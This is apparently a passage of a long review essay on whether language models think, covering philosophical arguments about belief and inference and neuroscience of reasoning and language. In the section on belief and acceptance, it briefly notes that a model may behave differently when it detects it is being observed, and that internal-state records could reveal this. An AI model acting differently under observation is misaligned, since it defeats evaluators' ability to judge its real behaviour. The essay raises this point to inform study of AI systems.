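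Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a related view by comparing beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act and feel in certain ways. An extravert's brain explains those dispositions, but someone with all the same dispositions and a very unusual brain would be just as extraverted. Unlike Dennett, Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experience is part of the pattern. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous refuses to wear them and also feels some revulsion when she sees them.

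The intentional stance is useful with chatbots. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan gives the example of telling a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote a paper he has never heard of. This helps her make sense of what the chatbot says next, and is much easier than describing what its weights predispose it to print. But Shanahan had argued earlier, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), that even under the intentional stance, a bare language model with no system built around it does not know that a person is asking the questions.

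The stance is justified by its predictions, so it can fail. Someone who believes that the author of a certain novel is Smith can also tell you which novel Smith wrote. Research from 2023 that Rapaport cites found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn that B is A. Anyone who treated those models as ordinary believers would have predicted the wrong answer. On Dennett's view, this counts against the models' having had that belief, and we can see it without examining a circuit. His view also makes belief a matter of degree. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but this tells us almost nothing we couldn't learn from a glance at its design. By contrast, nobody has a better way to predict what a large language model will say about French history than to consider what it knows.

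### The argument from what we say about chatbots

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from a remark that most users would make without a second thought. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you the answer. They then argue in small steps:

1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic.
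3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. Answering a question is an action, and actions have intentions and goals behind them.
5. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with a mind much like ours. They argue that we find out what people know by asking them, which is why schools set tests. A critic who grants that the chatbot answered a question but denies that it knew the answer has to explain why right answers are a sign of knowledge in a pupil but not in a chatbot.

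Cappelen and Dever's view is close to Dennett's, but they take the behaviour to be strong evidence of a mind, not what having a mind consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer. He could be innocent, but that bare possibility gives us no reason to change our minds. They treat Block's lookup-table machine as a similar reminder that evidence can mislead. To make a stronger objection, a sceptic must name something that people have and chatbots lack, and then show that thinking requires it.

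The argument depends mostly on the first remark, though. "It understands the question" is already a conclusion, and a more neutral observer would report only that the chatbot gave a fitting reply. The comparison with Jones makes this easy to miss. Detectives know roughly how often a person found with a knife beside a body turns out to be the killer, because other evidence usually settles the matter later. We have no such record for machines that give fitting replies. Cappelen and Dever can answer that none of us has such a record for other people either.

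### What a shared body and history add

Konigsberg's reply to Turing, that other people share our kind of body and upbringing, applies here too. This similarity supports the inference from their behaviour to thought in two ways. It makes it likely from the start that they think, since each of us knows that our own brain, which is of the same kind, does. It also leaves little room for another explanation of their behaviour. It is a serious possibility that a language model is reproducing the sort of thing people say, but nobody suspects this of a friend who says she has worked out where she left her keys.

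Researchers can deal with the rival explanation by setting problems nobody has solved before, but they can't give an AI system the body and childhood it lacks. This matters less if something other than shared history can make another mind likely, as an example of Schwitzgebel's suggests. He imagines an alien, utterly unlike us inside, that comes across an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say the alien believes the dungarees are hideous, although it has no ancestor in common with us. However, Schwitzgebel stipulates that the alien feels the revulsion, which an observer could not check. The alien also did not learn its reactions by studying ours, as a chatbot did.

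Palminteri and Wu (2026) give a different answer in *Beyond computational equivalence*, a paper about consciousness. They accept that finding the human process in a machine would be good evidence, but they object to requiring it. Psychologists infer the mind's procedures from behaviour, as Sternberg did when he timed people's answers about memorised digits. Nobody observes those procedures directly in the brain. If M comes from work like Sternberg's, a person who refuses to trust behaviour has no way to find M. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses all behavioural evidence, but it doesn't show that a pleasant conversation is as informative as Sternberg's timings, which he collected to tell one procedure from another.

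### Belief and acceptance

Researchers who look inside a model face a difficulty, which Friedman and Duede (2026) describe for the case of belief in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. The usual method is to list what beliefs do and search for an internal state that does the same. A belief should generally be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, turn up across many topics and guide what the system says. Researchers search for such a state with the same sort of simple program that can read grammatical number from a model's internal activity, but they train it to tell true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary".

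If the program succeeds, the model seems to track truth. But one early program of this kind, trained on positive statements, failed on sentences containing "not". Later programs have done better, though Friedman and Duede think a problem remains. The internal state might stand for "true" or for "widely believed by experts", and on most lists both labels would apply to the same sentences.

Their main example concerns the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not you believe it. Suppose two hikers reach a mountain stream and both filter the water before drinking. One believes the stream is contaminated. The other thinks it is probably clean, but she has a filter, so she treats the water as contaminated to be safe. If she had lost the filter and were very thirsty,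 she would treat it as clean. The first hiker would still believe it was contaminated however thirsty she became, and would change her mind only if she learned something new about the water.

At the stream, the two hikers do the same thing. Each has a state in her head that guides her actions and fits with her other plans, so each state would meet most of the conditions on the list. But acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence. To tell which of the two a model has, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what the model does. Friedman and Duede conclude that searching inside the model can't by itself identify a belief.

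They borrow a precedent from research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals came mainly from other fish, and that prey produced small, local ones. When they tested local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would never have revealed.

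The fish story is also a reason to look inside, provided that someone has watched the animal first. Researchers can record a model's internal states while they vary the stakes. Behaviour alone can mislead, because, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If it became more careful during a test because it detected the observer, its behaviour would look like acceptance, and a record of its internal states might be the only way to discover the real cause. Their argument therefore counts against inferring a belief from a single internal pattern, but it is much less of a problem for a criterion that specifies how the pattern should change across contexts.

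### The argument from rationality

Those who go by reasons can reject behaviourism and the human template together. The best-known recent example is an argument that Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, put forward:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, because nothing can be rational and not rational at once. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), a reply to the argument, explains the premises in detail. A thinker is rational in this sense if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

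The first premise allows for ordinary human error. Stoljar and Zhang imagine a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that the creature isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one.

The second premise depends on what ChatGPT's evidence is about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that this evidence concerns only which words tend to follow which. The fact that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" implies nothing about any city. If ChatGPT draws conclusions about France from evidence about words, it makes the same mistake every time. If its conclusions are only about words, the inference may be correct, but then ChatGPT isn't thinking about the world.

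That premise was open to doubt in 2024 and is harder to defend for the models of 2026. A person who has never been to Antarctica can learn from books that it is cold, and this evidence is about Antarctica even though it comes in words. Some models also don't depend on text alone. Shanahan remarks that nobody can ask a simple text chatbot whether the pot is full of water, but that some models also take in pictures, fetch web pages or run code. A model that writes a program, runs it and corrects the faulty line when it fails has responded to something that happened. The error message reaches the model as tokens, but what we see reaches us as nerve signals, and we don't conclude from this that all our evidence is about nerves.

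Mathematics is another difficult case for the premise. If the model that proved the local smoothing conjecture made inferences, a great many of them must have been correct. Models still state falsehoods with confidence, and some change their answers when a question is reworded, but people make both mistakes too, and the standard was "most cases". None of this establishes that the models think. A sceptic can say that they have no beliefs and so can be neither rational nor irrational, but that is a different argument and needs its own support.

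### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the first premise. Being irrational means making bad inferences, but a bad inference is still an inference, and making inferences is thinking. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's proof doesn't conclude that the pupil drew no inference. So if ChatGPT were irrational, it would be a thinker.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian's account of inference supports this view. He holds that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion for that reason. Someone who remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet has made an inference, because she takes the rain as a reason to think so. If the word "rain" merely brings umbrellas to mind, she hasn't inferred anything. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row and decides that black is due is also reasoning, because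 he takes the run of reds to support his conclusion. He is wrong about the support, and we can criticise him for it.

Stoljar and Zhang could reply that we recognise the gambler's inference as an inference because he gets so much else right. If a creature never got anything right, we might have no grounds for calling any of its transitions an inference, and their premise was about such a creature.

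A third possibility is that a system is neither rational nor irrational because it moves between thoughts purely by association. Gottlieb and colleagues think this is the most likely case if models think at all. They illustrate association with someone who vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and now feels sick when she smells it. Telling her that the fish was fine and that somebody had poisoned it won't help, because reasons don't change the association. It weakens only through extinction, where she repeatedly encounters the smell without getting sick, or counterconditioning, where the smell is paired with something pleasant.

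This suggests a test. If extinction and counterconditioning can change a transition between thoughts but reasons can't, the transition is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does.

| Way of changing the model | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that always followed "sleep" with "furiously" reads Wikipedia and stops | Extinction |
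| Training on people's ratings | Low scores stop a model from replying "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting, such as how randomly it picks words | Its answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Not a direct change to any one transition, so it reveals nothing either way |
| Talking to it | A user tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a response to reasons |

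The last row matters most because a chatbot will often change its answer when given a good objection. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look like associative learning. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, apparently by finding the rule. But they argue that nobody can act for a reason without believing it, that a model's beliefs are stored in its weights, and that the weights don't change during a conversation. They conclude that the model can't come to believe what the user tells it, so it can't be changing its answer for that reason.

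This sets too high a standard for belief. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he could still take in what someone had just told him and answer accordingly. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. A model could hold a passing judgement in its internal activity, or in the text it has written so far, while its weights stay fixed. A chatbot that withdraws a conclusion when told that its premise was false does what the person with the lutefisk couldn't. The frozen weights are therefore poor evidence that language models have purely associative minds, though such minds may well be possible.

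It is harder to say whether a model meets Boghossian's condition. We could ask it for its reasons, but its answer may be wrong. When the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in translating a text about Vera T. Sós, it replied that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked him how he knew that this was the real explanation. People are not reliable at explaining their own actions either, and some patients who have had surgery to separate their brain hemispheres confidently give wrong explanations. A better approach would be to put a man's name in the text and see whether the pronouns changed. A change would show that the name made a difference, though perhaps not that the model took it to be a reason.

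### How much of the question is about words

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that some of the resistance to their view is a dispute about the word "thinking". When the word "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind, people readily say "that made me think of lawyers". Someone who reserves "thinking" for working towards a conclusion or a plan will say that no thinking took place. The two sides agree about what happened in the person's head and differ only on whether to call it "thinking".

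Turing predicted that usage would change, and that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport points out that the word "computer" had already changed in Turing's work. In his 1936 paper it meant a person who does calculations, and by 1950 he was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. The word had widened because people needed a term for what the two had in common, not because anyone had discovered that the new machines were computers in the old sense.

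Schwitzgebel argues that the same would happen with belief. Suppose we decided that only creatures with our internal design have beliefs, and invented the word "schmelief" for the matching state in everyone else. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. We would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan share, since that is our reason not to give either of them a pair as a present. The third word would be the useful one, and he thinks it would name what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

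The question is only partly about words, because not everyone accepts that usage settles it. If "thinking" works like "gold", people could all agree to call a machine a thinker and be wrong, as people once were about pyrites. Even if usage did settle it, and English speakers agreed tomorrow that language models think, researchers still wouldn't know which procedures the models use or on what kinds of problem those procedures fail. They also wouldn't know whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its answer, or whether it believes what it says or merely accepts it for the length of a conversation.

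The new usage would also leave open whether the models have any experience. Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for a state that does everything a belief does except involve consciousness. He expects people to find it convenient to say that a nursing robot believes* the pills are in the second drawer, and then to drop the asterisk. He also expects scientists to disagree for a long time about whether such a robot is conscious.

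## Whether enough is known about human thought to write the criteria

To look inside a machine for the process behind human thinking, we have to know what that process is. Neuroscientists have mapped parts of the brain that people use when they reason. Philosophers have tried to define what makes one thought follow from another, and some writers hold that thinking is a kind of prediction. Each approach would give a different criterion, and a machine could pass one and fail another.

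### Reasoning and language in the brain

Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has collected a good deal of evidence against Socrates's description of thinking as the soul talking to itself. Many people who notice an inner voice would agree with Socrates, and if he was right, a machine that writes out its reasoning in English already resembles a human thinker in an important way.

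The laboratory mostly uses functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of where the brain is working harder. To find someone's language network, researchers scan the person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then look for areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) describe a group of strongly interconnected areas, including parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes, that handle language whether people are hearing, reading or producing it. Another group, the multiple-demand network, lies in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. It responds to many kinds of difficult task, and people with damage to it get worse at solving unfamiliar problems.

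Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, scanned 29 adults, of whom between 17 and 23 did each reasoning task. In one task, people saw the list 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7 and had to find the rule, which might be to copy the last number to the front. In another, they picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. The third task used deductions of the two forms below, though about such things as coloured blocks rather than the weather, and half of them used made-up words:

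- *Easier:* If it is raining, the streets are wet. It is raining. So the streets are wet.
- *Harder:* If it is raining, the streets are wet. The streets are not wet. So it is not raining.

Both forms take about the same amount of reading, so if people deduce in language, the language network should respond more to the harder one. Kean and colleagues made similar comparisons for the other tasks.

| Comparison | Language network | Multiple-demand network |
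|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden rule, against applying a known one | Very small response | Strong response |
| Harder pattern puzzles, against easier ones | No reliable response | Strong response |
| Harder deductions, against easier ones | No reliable response | No reliable response |

The language network was active throughout the deduction task because people had to read the problems, but it was no more active during harder deductions than easier ones. Both kinds of problem required deduction, so this comparison can't rule out that the language network contributes equally to both.

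Two men with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, provide a stronger test. S.A. and G.S. had great difficulty telling who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin." Yet S.A., aged 78, found 19 of 25 number rules, and G.S., aged 50, found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 people of similar age without brain damage. They also solved 25 and 26 of 30 pattern puzzles, well above the average for their ages. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language* reports that the men could use gestures or sketches to convey the rules they had found.

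Other evidence seems to count against this. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) found in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* that people with worse aphasia also did worse on complex reasoning. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas as well as the language network. Someone who loses both abilities may therefore have lost each for a separate reason. But someone who reasons well with almost no grammar is unlikely to be relying on grammar to do it.

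A bigger weakness is that both men learned to reason long before they lost their language, so their results don't show whether a child could learn to reason without language. They also didn't do the deduction task, which requires reading. The pattern puzzles involve some deduction, but they also involve guessing at rules.

Harder deductions did produce a response in other frontal and parietal areas. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, also from Fedorenko's laboratory, identifies a network of frontal areas that responds to deduction, rule-finding, pattern puzzles, multiplication and division. This network is separate from the language and multiple-demand networks, and from those used to reason about physical objects and other people. Other laboratories still need to confirm the finding, because results in this field have conflicted before. Wang, Zhang and colleagues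 (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, pooled data from 38 articles on deduction after finding that earlier studies disagreed.

One criterion these maps suggest is that a machine should reason with different parts from the ones it uses for language, so that researchers could disable its grammar and leave its logic intact. But nobody has shown that this separation is part of what makes human reasoning work, and it may be an accident of evolution. Kean said that other architectures might support complex thought too (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*).

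The evidence is more useful for ruling out a candidate for M. If adults can reason with hardly any language, M is not a procedure for manipulating English sentences. In that case, a chain of thought in English isn't enough to make a model resemble a human reasoner.

### From where to how

Someone who watches the electricity meters in a factory may learn that the north building works hardest when orders for chairs come in. They won't learn how to make a chair. Brain scans have a similar limitation, and Kean and colleagues list several rival accounts of what people do when they reason. Applied to the harder deduction above, the accounts go roughly like this:

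- *Mental models.* People imagine a rainy street, see that it would be wet, and notice that the actual street doesn't match.
- *Schemas.* People use a stored template of how rain and streets usually go together.
- *Mental logic.* People apply a general rule to "if P then Q" and "not Q", whatever P and Q are.
- *A probabilistic language of thought.* People run something like a small computer program over their concepts. The concepts carry probabilities, so the answer may be that it is almost certainly not raining.

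A machine that worked in one of these ways might not work in any of the others, so anyone writing a criterion at the level of procedure has to choose between them. The brain maps can help a little with that choice. If people solve deductions with mental models, harder deductions should increase activity in areas for imagery or working memory. The multiple-demand network responds strongly when people have to remember the positions of squares in a grid, but it didn't respond more to harder deductions. That is some evidence against mental models, at least for these problems, though Kean and colleagues leave the choice to future studies.

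*The best game in town*, a survey of evidence from several branches of psychology, concedes that there is no consensus about the format of mental representations, but argues that the evidence repeatedly points to a language of thought. It lists six features that tend to occur together. The first two are that thoughts have separate parts and that a part stays the same whatever role it plays, so that the same idea of Anna occurs in "Anna pushed Ben" and "Ben pushed Anna". The others are a structure that applies properties to things, logical operators such as "not" and "if", the ability to use a thought in many different inferences, and abstract content. Researchers could turn these features into a checklist for machines, but anyone who thinks that people reason with mental images would have little reason to accept it.

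### What makes a step an inference

Another approach defines inference by how a system moves between thoughts, wherever in the brain that happens. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, starts with a basic neural network trained to label photographs. The network learns many separate associations, such as labelling one kind of picture "train" and another "cherry". This is content-specific computation, in which how the network should treat trains is almost no guide to how it should treat cherries. Content-general computation, which Shea calls "non-content-specific", applies the same principle to every input.

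Shea's examples include game-playing programs with a memory. Such a program stores each screen it meets, the move it made and how the game went afterwards. When it meets a new screen, it estimates the value of a move by averaging the results of that move on similar screens, and gives closer matches more weight:

value = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

Here r is the result of a stored episode and s is its similarity to the present one. Suppose the three closest episodes are two wins (r = 1), with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and one loss (r = 0), with a similarity of 0.5. The estimate is (0.9 + 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.75. The calculation is the same whatever the screens show.

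Both styles have drawbacks. Habits are slow to learn but quick to use, and learning new ones can erase old ones. The program with a memory can learn from a single episode, but its decisions take more computation as the memory grows. Shea thinks that human thought combines the two styles and that concepts connect them. Someone's concept of a dog, for instance, may bring barking to mind out of habit, and can also appear in an argument about whether the lease allows pets. This gives the criterion that a machine should be capable of both kinds of computation and use the same internal states in both.

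Even then, the result depends on the level at which researchers describe the system. Every neural network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever its input is about, so they would all count as content-general if researchers looked only at the arithmetic. Shea instead applies the distinction to the patterns of activity that represent things.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, define the simplest step that counts as an inference, which they call a bare inferential transition. A step from one thought to another has to meet three conditions:

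1. *Both thoughts have parts, as sentences do.* There is a right way to divide "Bananas are often yellow" into meaningful parts. A photograph of a banana can be cut anywhere, and each piece still shows part of the scene.
2. *A built-in rule connects the thoughts through their structure.* Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow moves to the thought that Bertha is a cow, and would make the same move with a grey horse.
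3. *Nothing else is responsible for the step.*

"Built-in" means that the system makes this kind of move whenever a thought has the right structure, unless something interferes. The person doesn't have to think of the rule. Lewis Carroll explained in 1895 that if people could use a rule only by adding it to their premises, they would need another rule for using that premise, and so on for ever. The rule also has to be logical. A mind that went straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a rule that applies only to rain, not a logical rule.

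Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite evidence that people take such steps without noticing. In a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, people read a statement of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed P for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for people to see it consciously, and this made Q easier to process. Flashing Q did not make P easier to process. If people had merely associated P with Q, the effect should have worked in both directions.

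That experiment suggests a criterion precise enough to use. Given "if P then Q", a system should infer Q from P but not P from Q, whatever P and Q are about, and should do so because of the structure of the statements.

The account still has gaps. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a rule can be built into a system that seldom follows it, because other processes may keep interfering. Researchers would therefore have to find out what caused a machine's lapses before they could say that it lacked the rule. The account also less easily explains how people work out a rule from examples, as Kean and colleagues' participants did with lists of numbers. For this, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on other people's theories of probabilistic thought.

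Philosophers also disagree about whether a built-in rule is enough for inference. Boghossian's condition is that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a built-in rule satisfies an implicit version of this condition. Shea has since argued, in *Metacognition of inferential transitions*, that ordinary conscious inference also involves a feeling that the conclusion follows.

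Buckner sets a lower standard in *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), because he wants an account that covers animals and infants. An animal may recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind and act accordingly. Buckner argues that this can be a rational inference if the judgement of similarity responds to the animal's reasons for acting, picks out features that fit the animal's environment, and is to some degree under the animal's control.

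### One deduction, two ways to reach it

Suppose Rosa and Tom both read that if it's raining, the streets are wet, and then that the streets are dry. Both conclude that it isn't raining. Rosa relies on the form of the argument, and could reason the same way if it used made-up words, such as Kean and colleagues' "teps" and "ag". Tom barely reads the first sentence, because he knows what a dry day looks like.

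| Account | Rosa, by rule | Tom, by familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shea | Content-general computation | Content-specific computation, which is also part of human thought |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | An inference, if her thoughts have parts and the rule is built in | Probably an association, although his conclusion is right |
| Buckner | An inference | An inference, if dryness is his reason and he could think again on noticing that the street has a roof |

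People reach the answer in both ways, so more research on people won't by itself settle which way the test should require. If the test requires Rosa's way, it will exclude much of what we ordinarily call thinking, such as a doctor recognizing measles from the look of a rash. If Tom's way is enough, many animals will pass, and some fairly simple programs might too.

Millière and Buckner describe a similar choice in research on whether neural networks can recombine familiar parts in new ways. Some researchers compare the networks with an ideal symbol system that always applies its rules, and others compare them with people, who sometimes fail to apply rules. A test based on human thought should presumably use people as the standard, including their lapses.

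### Thinking as prediction

In *Open Mind*, a New Yorker essay arguing that AI is thinking, Somers (2025) defines thinking much more broadly, as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. Somers takes this definition partly from Eric Baum's 2003 book *What is Thought?*, according to Newport in *When it Comes to AI*.

A compressed model captures many observations in something much smaller. Of the two programs Chen and colleagues imagine, only EQUATION would be thinking, because it uses Newton's formula, which is such a model.

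Somers argues that language models have compressed what people write. A model represents each word as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If you start at "Paris", subtract "France" and add "Italy", the nearest word is "Rome". The step from a country to its capital is roughly the same each time, so the model can use it in place of a long list of capitals. Somers doesn't believe that ChatGPT has an inner life, but he thinks it grasps what is going on, and that this kind of understanding is mostly unconscious in people too.

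If the definition is used as a criterion, a system passes when it makes predictions using an internal model much smaller than the material it learned from. Language models pass almost automatically, because developers train them to predict text and their weights are too few to store it all. But a program that forecasts tomorrow's weather from a set of equations also passes, so passing is not much evidence of thinking.

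Newport praises Somers for looking at how the models work, and agrees that they contain an impressive amount of knowledge. He mainly disputes a biologist's comparison of a language model to a baby that runs little experiments to get what it wants. Newport replies that after training, an unchanging network produces every word. He argues that it doesn't want anything, plan or learn, and that it has no model of the world that it can update.

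Part of this reply is out of date, since software agents now plan and can update their picture of a task even though their weights stay fixed. But Newport is still right that prediction alone is not enough, because a system also has to use its predictions to reach a conclusion or a plan, for example by trying out an action in its internal model before choosing it. A criterion that included this step would be harder to pass and closer to what psychologists study as planning.

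### Neuroscience on a chip

Whichever account of M researchers prefer, they need methods that can reveal how a brain works. Those methods are hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested them instead on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

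The researchers had a complete wiring diagram of the chip, which neuroscientists would love to have for a human brain, but it didn't explain what the connections were for. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, some turned out to be essential for just one of the games. Each transistor does a tiny job, such as part of an addition, that one game needs and another doesn't, so a careless researcher could wrongly conclude that a particular transistor was dedicated to Donkey Kong.

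Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in producing it. The most successful method looked for activity patterns shared by many transistors. It recovered traces of two real features, the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal that controls whether it reads from or writes to memory.

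None of the methods revealed the procedure the chip follows. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next one, moving numbers between a few small stores as it does so. An engineering student can learn this in an afternoon. The proposal needs this kind of description of thought.

Brains may be easier to study than chips in some ways. Brain areas specialise to some extent, whereas a chip uses the same circuits for every program. Neuroscientists can also design tasks to separate one explanation from another, as Kean and colleagues did with easier and harder deductions. Jonas and Kording used only three existing games in their study of a chip.

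The study is a bigger problem for some claims about reasoning than for others. If the chip still runs Pitfall without a certain transistor, it doesn't need that transistor to run Pitfall. The parallel conclusion about S.A. and G.S. is nearly as safe, though other areas may have taken over some functions after the damage. It is riskier to infer what a part does from when it is active. The claim that certain frontal areas are specialised for abstract reasoning depends on that kind of inference, though it draws on several well-chosen tasks.

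### Predicting the brain and explaining it

Some neuroscientists now hope to make progress by training neural networks on vast amounts of brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large models of human or mouse brains this year. The developers hope that more data will keep improving the results, as it did for language models.

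In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body.

Jonas and Kording's chip shows why accurate prediction may not be enough. A network trained on recordings of the chip might predict the state of every transistor without anyone learning that the chip fetches and decodes instructions. Researchers would then have to explain the network as well as the chip. A network that accurately modelled a human brain could leave them with the same problem, but it would be much easier to study than the brain. They could switch off any part of it, run it a million times and try experiments that ethics committees would not allow on a person. The model could therefore help them find M, but they would still have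 to extract a description of the procedure from it and check that description against real brains.

If no explanation of human thought can leave out the body, M may involve the body too. Most language models would then fail the test at once, unless the criterion described the body's contribution generally enough that something else could provide it.

### Learning about brains from machines

Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Somers that we had learned more about the essence of intelligence from advances in machine learning than from anything neuroscience had discovered in the past hundred years. She said that ChatGPT "radically demystifies thinking". Research into how AI models represent faces helped her own team predict which neurons in a macaque's brain would fire when the monkey saw a particular face, and reconstruct the face from the firing.

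Recognising a face is different from working out a plan, and a machine that does something well shows only one way of doing it. Another neuroscientist, Jonathan Cohen of Princeton, told Somers that the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, is a deep-learning mechanism "to a first approximation", though he also stressed AI's limitations. That comparison is too coarse to serve as a criterion, because every deep neural network would meet it. But Tsao could be right that researchers will get their best ideas about human thought from machines.

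If she is, a theory of human thought that came from AI could still be used to judge whether AI thinks, as long as researchers first tested the theory on people. Without that test, the reasoning would be circular, because researchers would find a mechanism in language models, adopt it as their theory of human thought, and then conclude that language models think because they have it. Tsao's team could check ideas from AI against the activity of real neurons.

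The harder problem is that ideas taken from machines will tend to describe what people and machines have in common. If people also do something that no present machine does, researchers who rely on those ideas may never think of it, and M will be missing the part that a machine would fail on. It would therefore be sensible to take some of the criteria from work that didn't draw on language models, such as Sternberg's timings of memory search or the experiment in which people drew a conclusion from a premise they hadn't consciously seen.

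## Whether models and people show the same pattern of effort and error

Sternberg could study a process he couldn't see because different procedures slow down on different problems. *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (2020) applies the same reasoning to neural networks that recognise images. If a network's computations resemble the brain's at some level of abstraction, the images that take the network longest to recognise should also take people longest.

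Errors support a similar inference. Two pupils who both score 70% on a test may have learned different methods. If they miss the same questions, they are more likely to have learned the same method, and more likely still if they write the same wrong answers.

Average response times can mislead, because people also answer quickly when they give up and guess. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a simulation of people working out what a speaker means. In the simulation, correct answers to more complex problems came sooner on average than correct answers to simpler ones, because quick, lucky guesses lowered the average.

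### The same problems take longer

Reasoning models made it possible to compare effort on problems that take people some thought. In November 2025 a team led by Fedorenko gave people and models the same problems, and measured people's response times and the number of tokens in each model's chain of thought (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*). They didn't time the models because a model's speed depends more on the computer than on the effort the problem takes, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

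Six of the seven types of problem were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements about whether statements were consistent, relational problems (if A is left of B and B is left of C, where is A?) and intuitive judgements about causes. The seventh was ARC, a set of puzzles in which pairs of coloured grids show a transformation that the solver must apply to a new grid. The number of people who did each of the first six types ranged from 24 for the syllogisms to 310 for the relational problems.

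The main model was DeepSeek-R1. Within each type of problem, the correlation between its token counts and people's times averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times (0.57 squared is 0.32). Across the seven types, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. With only seven points, one or two extreme ones can produce a high correlation, but five other reasoning models gave similar results.

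Syllogisms that contain "some are not" tend to be hard, so a model could have learned to write more whenever it sees those words, without doing more work on harder problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore chose problems whose wording gives no such clue. Each of 120 people read 40 very short stories from a set of 160, all with the middle missing, and picked the better of two explanations for each. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

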